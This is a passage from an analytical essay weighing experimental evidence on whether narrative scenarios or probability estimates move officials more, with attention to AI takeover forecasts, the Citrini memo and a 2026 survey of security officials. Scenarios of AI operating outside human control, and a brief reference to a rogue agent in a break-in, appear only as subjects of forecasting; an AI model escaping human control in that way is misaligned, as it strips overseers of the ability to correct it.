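The trials that put stories and data in front of officials don't show that stories move them more. In one, staff preferred a story but legislators preferred data, and in another, local politicians found the story the least convincing version. Lifland's case for writing scenarios is partly that a danger feels more real in a story than in an abstract argument, which suggests that a story should move officials more than a probability estimate does. The one clear advantage of stories is that people remember them for longer, but the evidence for this comes from the general public.

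Most of the trials measured only one or two of the four effects a document can have on officials (attention, memory, belief and action), and many relied on officials' self-reports.

### Policy briefs with stories and with data

In 2011 the public health researcher Ross Brownson and colleagues published a trial with American state legislators, their staff and senior state officials. They wrote four versions of a policy brief on breast cancer screening and gave each person one at random. Two versions emphasised data and two emphasised stories. Within each pair, one used statewide figures and the other local figures.

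*The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review, reports that the four briefs in the trial differed little. The data briefs had two statements with percentages about mammography, and the story briefs had two personal stories instead. All four contained the same figures on uninsured women and breast cancer deaths, and the same recommendations. The trial therefore compared data with a mixture of stories and data.

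All three groups found the briefs clear and credible, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5, but they differed on which one they would use. Staff favoured the story brief with state figures (p = 0.041), and legislators favoured the data brief with state figures (p = 0.018). Staff may need material that will interest a busy legislator, but the trial didn't test that explanation. Only 291 people replied, or 35% of those approached, and the review rates the trial at high risk of bias because of the missing answers. People may also say they would use a brief and then not use it.

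*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with elected local politicians, on using zoning rules to reduce obesity. The story brief followed two people in similar situations, one in an area zoned for single-family homes and the other in an area where homes and shops could mix. The table shows the share of politicians who agreed with each statement.

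| Version of the brief | It affected me emotionally | It gave a strong reason to act | I am likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 26% | 59% | 43% |
| Data with risks made easier to grasp | 28% | 52% | 47% |
| Story | 39% | 32% | 37% |
| Story and easier risks | 36% | 42% | 40% |

Only the differences in the middle column are too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.004). The researchers compared seven ratings, which made a chance finding more likely, but multiplying the p-value by seven to correct for this still gives only 0.028. The story may have affected readers more emotionally while persuading them less, although the emotional difference could be due to chance.

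The researchers invited 7,950 politicians, and 331 (about 4%) finished the survey, an even lower response rate than in Brownson's trial. Politicians who volunteer to assess a policy brief may like data more than their colleagues do. With about 80 people per version, the trial could also have missed a moderate difference in how likely politicians were to use the brief. Still, stories also backfired in an experiment on public investment in childcare, where narrative messages sometimes reduced state legislators' support.

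Experiments comparing stories with numbers are easy to confound if the two versions also differ in subject matter. *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* describes two briefs, "Saving Lives", which included stories about young people, and "Saving Dollars", which had cost figures and no stories. A politician who preferred the second might have liked the savings rather than the use of numbers. A trial comparing a story about AI takeover with an estimate of job losses would have the same problem.

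In all these trials, people already had the documents in front of them. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* measured an earlier step, whether state legislators opened an e-mail about child maltreatment. The first e-mail had a view rate of 22.8% when it offered state figures and the costs to public services, 14.8% with state figures alone and 18.5% with national figures. The differences were not significant in models that allowed for similarities within groups of legislators, and Dodson and colleagues note that only Democrats responded to the economic evidence. Every version used data, so the trial did not test the effect of stories. But more than three-quarters of the legislators sent the most successful version did not open it, so a better story inside it could not have influenced them.

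People can also approve of a document because they already agree with it. In a trial of briefs about farming projects, covered by the same systematic review, readers who already believed more strongly in the projects rated the brief more favourably. A high rating for a scenario could likewise reflect readers' existing beliefs rather than persuasion.

### Words and percentages in military decisions

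Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested 407 national security officials at two American military colleges in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Most were serving officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

The officials read short fictional accounts of a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. One group's accounts gave likelihoods in words, and the other's gave percentages. For example, intelligence analysts either thought it "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected site or put the chance at 65%. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information.

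This experiment tests what happens when an author puts numbers into a story, which Wack declined to do at Shell. Everyone in it read a story, so it can't show whether stories work better than numbers. Many intelligence professionals have a related worry that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and encourages leaders to act on it too quickly.

The results give no support to that fear. In the main sample of 208 officials, percentages made no significant difference overall (a drop in support of 0.10 points, p = 0.49). Of nine combinations of story and odds, only the hostage rescue with middling odds produced a clear drop. By itself this could be a fluke, because nine independent tests have a

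$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$$

chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. But the researchers also gave that version to 199 officials at the second college. Average support there was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Each difference is about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. A sample of 1,458 members of the public also became more cautious when they saw percentages.

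Among officials, the effect is well supported for the hostage rescue but not for the drone strike or the third operation, aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The effect probably arises because readers more easily forget that the hostages may well be somewhere else when they see "likely" than when they see "65%".

If the result carries over to AI, percentages would make officials more cautious about whatever a scenario recommends. A story in which inspectors will "probably" find the hidden chips might win more support for a treaty than one that gives them a 65% chance. Likewise, an advocate of racing China would lose support by putting a number on the chance of winning.

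Friedman and colleagues found that when officials had to produce estimates themselves, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases. The effect was largest among the weakest forecasters. Training might help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) later tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

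### What people remember a day later

Officials rarely act immediately after a briefing. A senator who hears a forecast in June may not vote until September, so it matters how long the forecast's effect lasts.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured this in a series of experiments with the public. Participants learned about imaginary products from their reviews. Some saw a statistic, such as how many of the reviews were positive, and others read one review describing a customer's experience. They then judged how likely another review was to be positive, straight away or a day later.

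Statistics changed beliefs more at first, as they should, since many reviews are better evidence than one. But over the next day the average effect of statistics faded by 73%, and the effect of stories by only 32%. Write $N$ for the initial effect of the statistic and $S$ for that of the story. The story has the larger effect on the second day if

$$0.68\,S > 0.27\,N,$$

that is, unless the statistic began with more than about two and a half times the effect. Suppose that the statistic moves a reader's estimate by 20 percentage points and the story moves it by 12 (invented figures). A day later, about 5 points of the statistic's effect remain, and about 8 points of the story's.

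In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the economists write that stories affect beliefs more than statistics in the long run because stories are easier to recall. They also warn that unrepresentative stories could make misperceptions persist.

This is the best experimental evidence in favour of scenarios, but it calls for some caution. The experiment covers only one day, and people cannot keep forgetting at that rate, because almost nothing of either the stories or the numbers would remain after a month. Officials also have aides and written briefings, which participants in an online experiment do not. Lord Fairfax, for example, had a campaign group's help with his speech, so he hardly had to rely on his memory for Amodei's estimate.

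Within the experiment, each review was a real observation, if only one of many, whereas a scenario about 2028 isn't an observation. A reader who remembers the scenario well therefore has no more evidence than one who forgets it.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in the beliefs they formed after false stories than after false numbers, even though those beliefs were further from what a rational reader would conclude. False stories also led people to imagine the events more. The effect appeared even among participants who said the story had not influenced them.

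A scenario's invented details are different from lies, but the last finding still makes it harder to trace a scenario's influence by asking its readers. If Vance said that *AI 2027* had not changed his mind, he could be sincere and wrong. An official who says a story did change their mind might be equally mistaken, so a record of what the official thought beforehand is better evidence than either statement.

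Subject matter also affects which form works better. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 61 studies, Traci Freling and colleagues found that statistics were generally more persuasive when emotional involvement was low, and anecdotes were more persuasive when it was high, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected the reader personally. This might explain why a story about zoning had little effect. It also suggests that stories should work well for AI takeover, which is an extremely severe threat. However, breast cancer is a serious threat to health, and the legislators in Brownson's study still preferred the data. Officials may be less emotionally involved because they mostly make decisions on other people's behalf, or they may have learned to distrust touching stories because lobbyists tell them so many.

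### When forecasters exchanged estimates

Numbers can also fail to persuade people who are comfortable with them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

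Over about four months the participants estimated the chances of various disasters, first alone and then in teams, and then they read other teams' arguments. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for good forecasts. Few people changed their minds much. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

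The tournament had no group that read a scenario, so we can't say whether a story would have done better. Participants also exchanged arguments, so the result is as much evidence against the power of reasoned debate as against bare numbers. They had little to lose by keeping their original forecasts, because nobody will know the answer to a question about 2100 for decades. They also finished before the release of ChatGPT, when there was much less visible progress in AI.

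An official who receives both medians can choose whichever suits an existing policy and still cite a respectable group of forecasters. A single scenario doesn't offer that choice, which may make it more persuasive but not more reliable.

### What American officials believed in 2026

Two members of the Forecasting Research Institute later helped to write *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 people who work on American national security. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. About 87% of respondents were current or former government employees, who had a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and intelligence leaders.

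The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. They expected an AI with human-level knowledge in every field by about 2032, although twenty of them thought it would never become superintelligent.

The survey can't establish what produced these beliefs, because it didn't randomly assign respondents a scenario or an estimate to read. *AI 2027*, which had been available for a year, could have influenced the answers, as could officials' alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model, which began in April. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, six days after the last answers came in, so that news can't have been a cause.

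The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues approached 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, and they acknowledge that people interested in AI risk may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, hosts a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The 33% is also hard to interpret, because a rogue agent in one company's servers and a worldwide takeover could both count as AI operating outside human control. On a loose reading, the break-in at Hugging Face qualified within a week of the survey's close. Most respondents evidently didn't have the worst case in mind, because only 26% gave a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2050. Someone who gave a 33% chance of losing control and a 3% chance of such a catastrophe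 must think that more than nine in ten losses of control would stop short of one. A scenario avoids this ambiguity by describing one loss of control, but readers then learn nothing about the others.

The published summaries gave different impressions of the 33% median. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". In fact, the typical respondent thought this was twice as likely not to happen, so an official who read only that summary would overestimate respondents' confidence. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) stayed closer to the data by putting a percentage in its headline.

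Only 56 respondents gave figures for both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable. Of these, 61%, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above their acceptable level. The foreword describes this group as a majority of respondents, but it is less than a third of the whole sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate could be slightly below their limit. Of those who answered the question about acceptable risk, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

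According to the foreword, officials had also reached the right verdict, but their institutions had not acted on it. Respondents similarly said that no process existed for turning a warning sign into a decision. If they are right, disbelief among officials was no longer the main obstacle in 2026. A more vivid story might further worry an official who already gives loss of control a one-in-three chance, but it wouldn't tell that official whom to call or which law to use.

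### A trial for AI scenarios

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence that the headlines changed beliefs, but the experiments didn't test scenarios, and they varied the subject of the message rather than its form.

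None of the studies described here compared the effects of an AI scenario and a probability estimate on serving officials, though a government or campaign group may have run such a trial without publishing it. For now, the claim that scenarios influence officials more than estimates do rests on anecdotes and on experiments about other subjects.

The trial would not be very difficult to run. Suppose a panel of forecasters has put the chance that a model's weights will be stolen by the end of 2028 at 20%. Every official would get the same page of background facts about security at AI companies. One group would then read the estimate, and another would read a story in which a contractor takes a bribe and copies the weights. A third group would read the story with the 20% printed at the top, and a fourth would read nothing more. Several writers should each supply a version of the story, since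 a trial with only one version would mostly test how well its author writes.

The researchers would ask each official for a probability before and after reading, to measure belief, and record how long they spent on the text, to measure attention. A month later they would ask for the probability again and find out what the officials remembered. To measure action, they could offer something that takes time, such as an hour's briefing on model security, and count how many attend. They could also check after six months whether the officials had changed anything at work. The systematic review includes a similar trial, in which researchers asked Canadian public health departments which policies on healthy weight they had in place. Departments that received tailored messages about the evidence reported a net gain of 1.67 policies or programmes, while those with access only to a website reported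 a small fall.

Military colleges would be a good place to find participants. Friedman and colleagues got response rates above 95% there, against 4% for the e-mails to local politicians. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. An effect as large as the one in the hostage rescue would need about 70 officials in each group. A more modest effect of 0.2 would need 392, or 1,568 across four groups, which is fewer than the 1,894 officials who took part in Jeffrey Friedman's later study.

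An effect on action would be harder to detect. If 10% of the officials who read the estimate came to the briefing, and 15% of those who read the story, the researchers would need about 680 people in each of those two groups to detect the difference. They might have to drop the other two groups to afford this. Officers at military colleges also seldom write AI policy, so a smaller trial with congressional staff would be a useful check, especially since Brownson's trial found that staff and legislators had different preferences.

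The researchers should decide beforehand what would count as a good result. Suppose that officials who read the story raise their estimate of the probability of a theft to 50%, while those who read the panel's number settle near 20%. The story would have had a larger effect, but if the panel is well calibrated, the officials who read the story would have ended up with a worse estimate.

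## How one detailed scenario can distort judgement and policy

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found in experiments that describing an event vividly or in detail can make people, even professional forecasters, judge it more likely.

### Adding a cause

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

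In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported that forecasters gave an average probability of 0.14% to a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations, but 0.47% to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension. The invasion is an extra step, so it cannot make the combination more likely than the suspension alone. The forecasters also thought a 30% drop in American oil consumption was more likely when the question mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36% against 0.22%). Canadian students rated a deadly flood more likely when it followed an earthquake in California (3.1% against 2.2%).

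If an invasion has a 2% chance of happening and a 15% chance of then causing a break in diplomatic relations (invented figures), the chance of both is 0.3%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that the 15% then raises their estimate of the chance of both.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second answer. When the question was about one man having a heart attack and an unrelated man being over 55, so that age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, only 29% made the mistake.

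A scenario writer could object that the question about Poland usefully reminded the forecasters that an invasion was possible. Poland was under martial law at the time, and anyone who hadn't considered an invasion had good reason to raise their estimate of a break after reading about one. If so, the group that saw only the break may have been further off, by answering too low. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. But a reminder doesn't explain the heart attack result well, because the students could see both options side by side.

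The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many errors of this kind disappear when a question asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by the economist Jason Collins, describes the dispute at length. As a precaution, a reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 futures that start from today and estimate in how many China steals a leading model by early 2027, then in how many of those China is also two months behind by August. The second number cannot be larger than the first.

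Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make a careful plan look too likely to succeed. A plan usually succeeds through one sequence of fairly likely steps, but it can fail in dozens of ways, each unlikely and therefore hard to picture. Plan A risks this error because its main story shows the agreement with China working. The agreement could collapse over an inspection, an election, a false alarm about the kill switches or something nobody has thought of.

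### Imagining one outcome and listing many

A story may make an event seem more likely without offering any new reasons to expect it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 American students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no difference, so imagining it was apparently enough to shift their expectations.

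In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its win-loss record showed no such effect. Asking specific, countable questions may therefore offer some protection against this effect, though one result about football is weak evidence.

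Imagining can also affect behaviour. In 1982 the psychologist Larry Gregory and colleagues found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

These results may also help explain why people in Kokotajlo's workshops moved to earlier dates. Imagining rapid progress for two hours would probably have made it feel more likely, whether or not their original dates were wrong.

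Judgements of probability also depend on how finely a question divides the possibilities. People assign a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They found that breaking an event into its parts, which they called unpacking, raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

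One possible explanation is that people take the list as a hint from the experimenter that those causes are important. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit could not be a hint from the experimenter, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

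Someone who has read about three ways AI could escape human control, but has seen slow progress mentioned only in a phrase, will tend to overestimate the chance of an escape. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a scenario for the normal technology view, which may have lost them some readers, since their rivals describe the future month by month.

### Tetlock's experts and the call for more scenarios

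The obvious way to counter the influence of one vivid scenario is to read several. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a similar approach by having political experts work through many scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. He described the results in his 2005 book on expert judgement.

Beforehand, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to *Mind Wide Open*, an account by the economist Bryan Caplan. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. The effect was worst for foxes working on their own specialty. Foxes, Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, are usually the better forecasters. A review of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory also lists totals above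 100% as the danger of open-mindedness.

Larsen has asked for many competing AI scenarios. If officials react as Tetlock's experts did, a second story won't cancel the first, and both futures will seem likelier than before. A reader can repair the total by dividing each estimate by the sum, so that a future rated at 40% in a set adding up to 158% becomes

$$\frac{40}{158} \approx 25\%.$$

This makes the numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate. Someone who has read four stories about disaster and one about a quiet decade will still assign too high a probability to disaster.

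There is some evidence that scenario methods can help. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme in which Tetlock took part, gave its forecasters less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. In *Better forecasting*, Collins considers this training a rare case of training against bias that worked. The scenario training included exploring assumptions and thinking through best and worst cases, but it also taught forecasters to make the probabilities of their options add up to 100%, a rule Tetlock's experts broke. We therefore can't tell how much imagining scenarios contributed. The result does suggest that a set of AI scenarios should come with an instruction to divide 100 points among them, including a share for "none of these".

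Many scenario planners would refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios, as Wack did at Shell. Derbyshire defends scenario planning in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* on the grounds that it considers plausibility and extreme outcomes rather than probability. That is a fair defence of exploratory scenarios used only to test whether a plan would survive, but not of a scenario forecast.

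### The memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by its founder James van Geelen and Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time AI agents have replaced large numbers of software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, and companies are spending the savings on more AI. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. People who have lost well-paid jobs can't pay their mortgages, and software companies are defaulting on their loans.

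*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* was presented as a thought exercise. Its preface, as reproduced by OODA Loop, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

The next day, the S&P 500 fell more than 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. Only 27% of stocks rose, according to DePorre (2026), a market columnist who called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that this may have been the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

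Investors had other reasons to sell. President Trump was replacing some tariffs with others, and TheStreet noted that the financial media blamed the tariff changes for most of the day, though its own columnist thought fear of AI did more damage. IBM fell 13%, its worst day in 25 years, after Anthropic added features to its programming tool Claude Code. Investors had also for some time been selling shares in companies that AI might disrupt. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic, in an essay that drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

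The best evidence for the memo's influence is the pattern of losses. The Edge Singapore reported that shares in delivery and payments companies fell as well as software shares, and neither a programming tool nor a change in tariffs is an obvious reason to sell shares in a payments company. Comparing companies named in the memo with similar ones it left out would provide stronger evidence. The memo probably caused part of the fall, but nobody can reliably say how much.

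Even if it caused all of the fall, few investors need have believed it. Suppose the memo's crisis would cut share prices by 38%, and that investors had given it no chance at all. A rise in its probability to $p$ would reduce prices by 1% if

$$0.38\,p = 0.01,$$

which makes $p$ about 2.6%. That could be a sensible response to a neglected danger. But investors had been discussing the same fears for months, and the memo did not rest on newly discovered facts, so the experiments on imagination offer a good explanation for why it moved anyone. Some traders may also have sold only because they expected others to.

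Economists mostly rejected the memo's scenario. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a reply by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight noted that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that surveys showed little growth in daily use of AI at work. He also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power, which would raise its price until some people were cheaper than machines. His main objection was that higher productivity raises incomes, so demand would collapse as in the memo only if wages disappeared and the owners of AI left their profits unspent.

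The memo's defenders had a historical precedent in Engels' pause, the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. It shows that gains can bypass workers for a long time, though it was far from a crash within two years. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a formal stress test published in March, reached conclusions between those of the two sides. In its simulations, very rapid AI adoption could cause a crisis-level shortfall in spending. The severity depended on how quickly new kinds of work appeared and on what governments did, and enough redistribution could eliminate the shortfall.

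A reporter asked the White House about the memo within two days. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, told Bloomberg that it "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"* reports that he also called it science fiction. The memo got official attention, but there is no sign that it changed beliefs, and no reported policy followed. Officials were also interested in the subject before the memo. Barr (2026), a governor of the Federal Reserve, had discussed AI and jobs five days before it came out, in the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*

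### Preparing for the wrong danger

Suppose two dangers would do equal harm, and their true chances are 2% and 5%. If a detailed story raises the estimate for the less likely one by a factor of about 3.4, as adding the Polish invasion did for the diplomatic break, an official will put it at nearly 7% and deal with it first. The factor may well be smaller for probabilities of this size, but any factor above 2.5 would reverse the order of the two dangers.

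People misjudge how likely events are even without reading a scenario. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, and found that people consistently overestimated some and underestimated others. The researchers had expected people to overestimate dramatic, heavily publicised deaths such as homicides and to underestimate "quiet killers".

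This problem also arises with AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, a humanities scholar remarks that the stories in Nick Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. The smallpox vaccination campaign and Britain's planning for influenza show the harm this error can do, although a story was only one cause of the campaign and the planning followed expert advice. Officials can limit the damage by favouring measures that would be useful even if the scenario were wrong. Better security at AI companies, for example, protects against criminals and disgruntled employees as well as Chinese spies.

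### Losing credibility when a date passes

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance by the end of 2027 will usually see 2027 end without it. That should do little harm to the forecaster's reputation. A sceptic who had said 2% would have been expecting a quiet year with 98% confidence, against the forecaster's 80%, so the quiet year favours the sceptic by a ratio of only

$$\frac{0.98}{0.80} \approx 1.2.$$

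But a reader who saw only a dated story may think its author was 90% sure. The ratio is then 0.98 to 0.10, or nearly ten to one, and the author looks like a crank. Marcus reacted in roughly this way when the *AI 2027* team postponed its dates. Evidence about how officials treat a forecaster after a missed date is otherwise mostly anecdotal.

The Citrini memo has a date in its title, so it faces the same test in June 2028. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* takes a better approach by stating in advance what would count as evidence against a crisis by 2028: wages in jobs exposed to AI have kept up with the average, new kinds of work have appeared as fast as in earlier waves of automation, falling prices have outweighed any squeeze on pay, and defaults in exposed industries have not risen. Officials can check all of these along the way and learn from partial results, whereas the passing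 of a date mostly generates press coverage.

### Neglecting other harms

The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" warned that frightening stories about extinction would draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments designed to test this worry, run between February and June 2024. The control group read nothing, and every other group read five headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

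The headlines about threats to humanity's survival raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People considered immediate harms more likely throughout, and in the first experiment their ratings of AI's capacity to cause them rose slightly.

The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop was not quite statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). A larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, or at most a small effect that appears only in some conditions.

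Gilardi concluded that public debate about current and future AI risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. For the public, the evidence supports him, although the study's five headlines are a much weaker exposure than a story that takes an hour to read. Governments are a harder case because a small staff can't write two emergency plans in the same week, even if its members worry about both risks. Britain's emergencies unit shelved most of its pandemic work to prepare for Brexit without anyone having to decide that pandemics mattered less.

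Campaigners have a separate reason to talk about more immediate harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. One of the four works at CFG, the think tank behind the five European scenarios, and the others work for campaigning or communications organisations. They therefore have practical experience of the problem, but also a professional interest in the answer.

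### When a vivid story helps

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall or picture it. They may therefore underrate a danger that has never occurred, and a story can partly make up for the missing experience. Herman Kahn called this "ersatz experience", a phrase that Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) cites in discussing why so many governments were unprepared for COVID-19. Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible.

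*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A scenario that gets a minister to look into a 1% risk of catastrophe has been useful, even if the minister briefly thinks the risk is 5%. But the same overestimate could do harm if it led straight to an expensive or dangerous measure.

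The defence of detailed scenarios therefore depends on how likely the reader already thought the danger was. Suppose the best available estimate of a danger is 10% and a story triples the reader's own estimate. An official who began at 2% ends at 6%, which is closer to the best estimate, but one who began at 10% ends at 30%, which is further from it. The story also has to describe something that could really happen, which engineers or other specialists can check. The official should get the probability from another source before spending much money.

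British officials in 2019 stood to benefit from a vivid story, because their only scenario for a new disease other than influenza involved 200 deaths. The American national security officials surveyed in 2026 stood to benefit much less, since half of them already put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33% or more.
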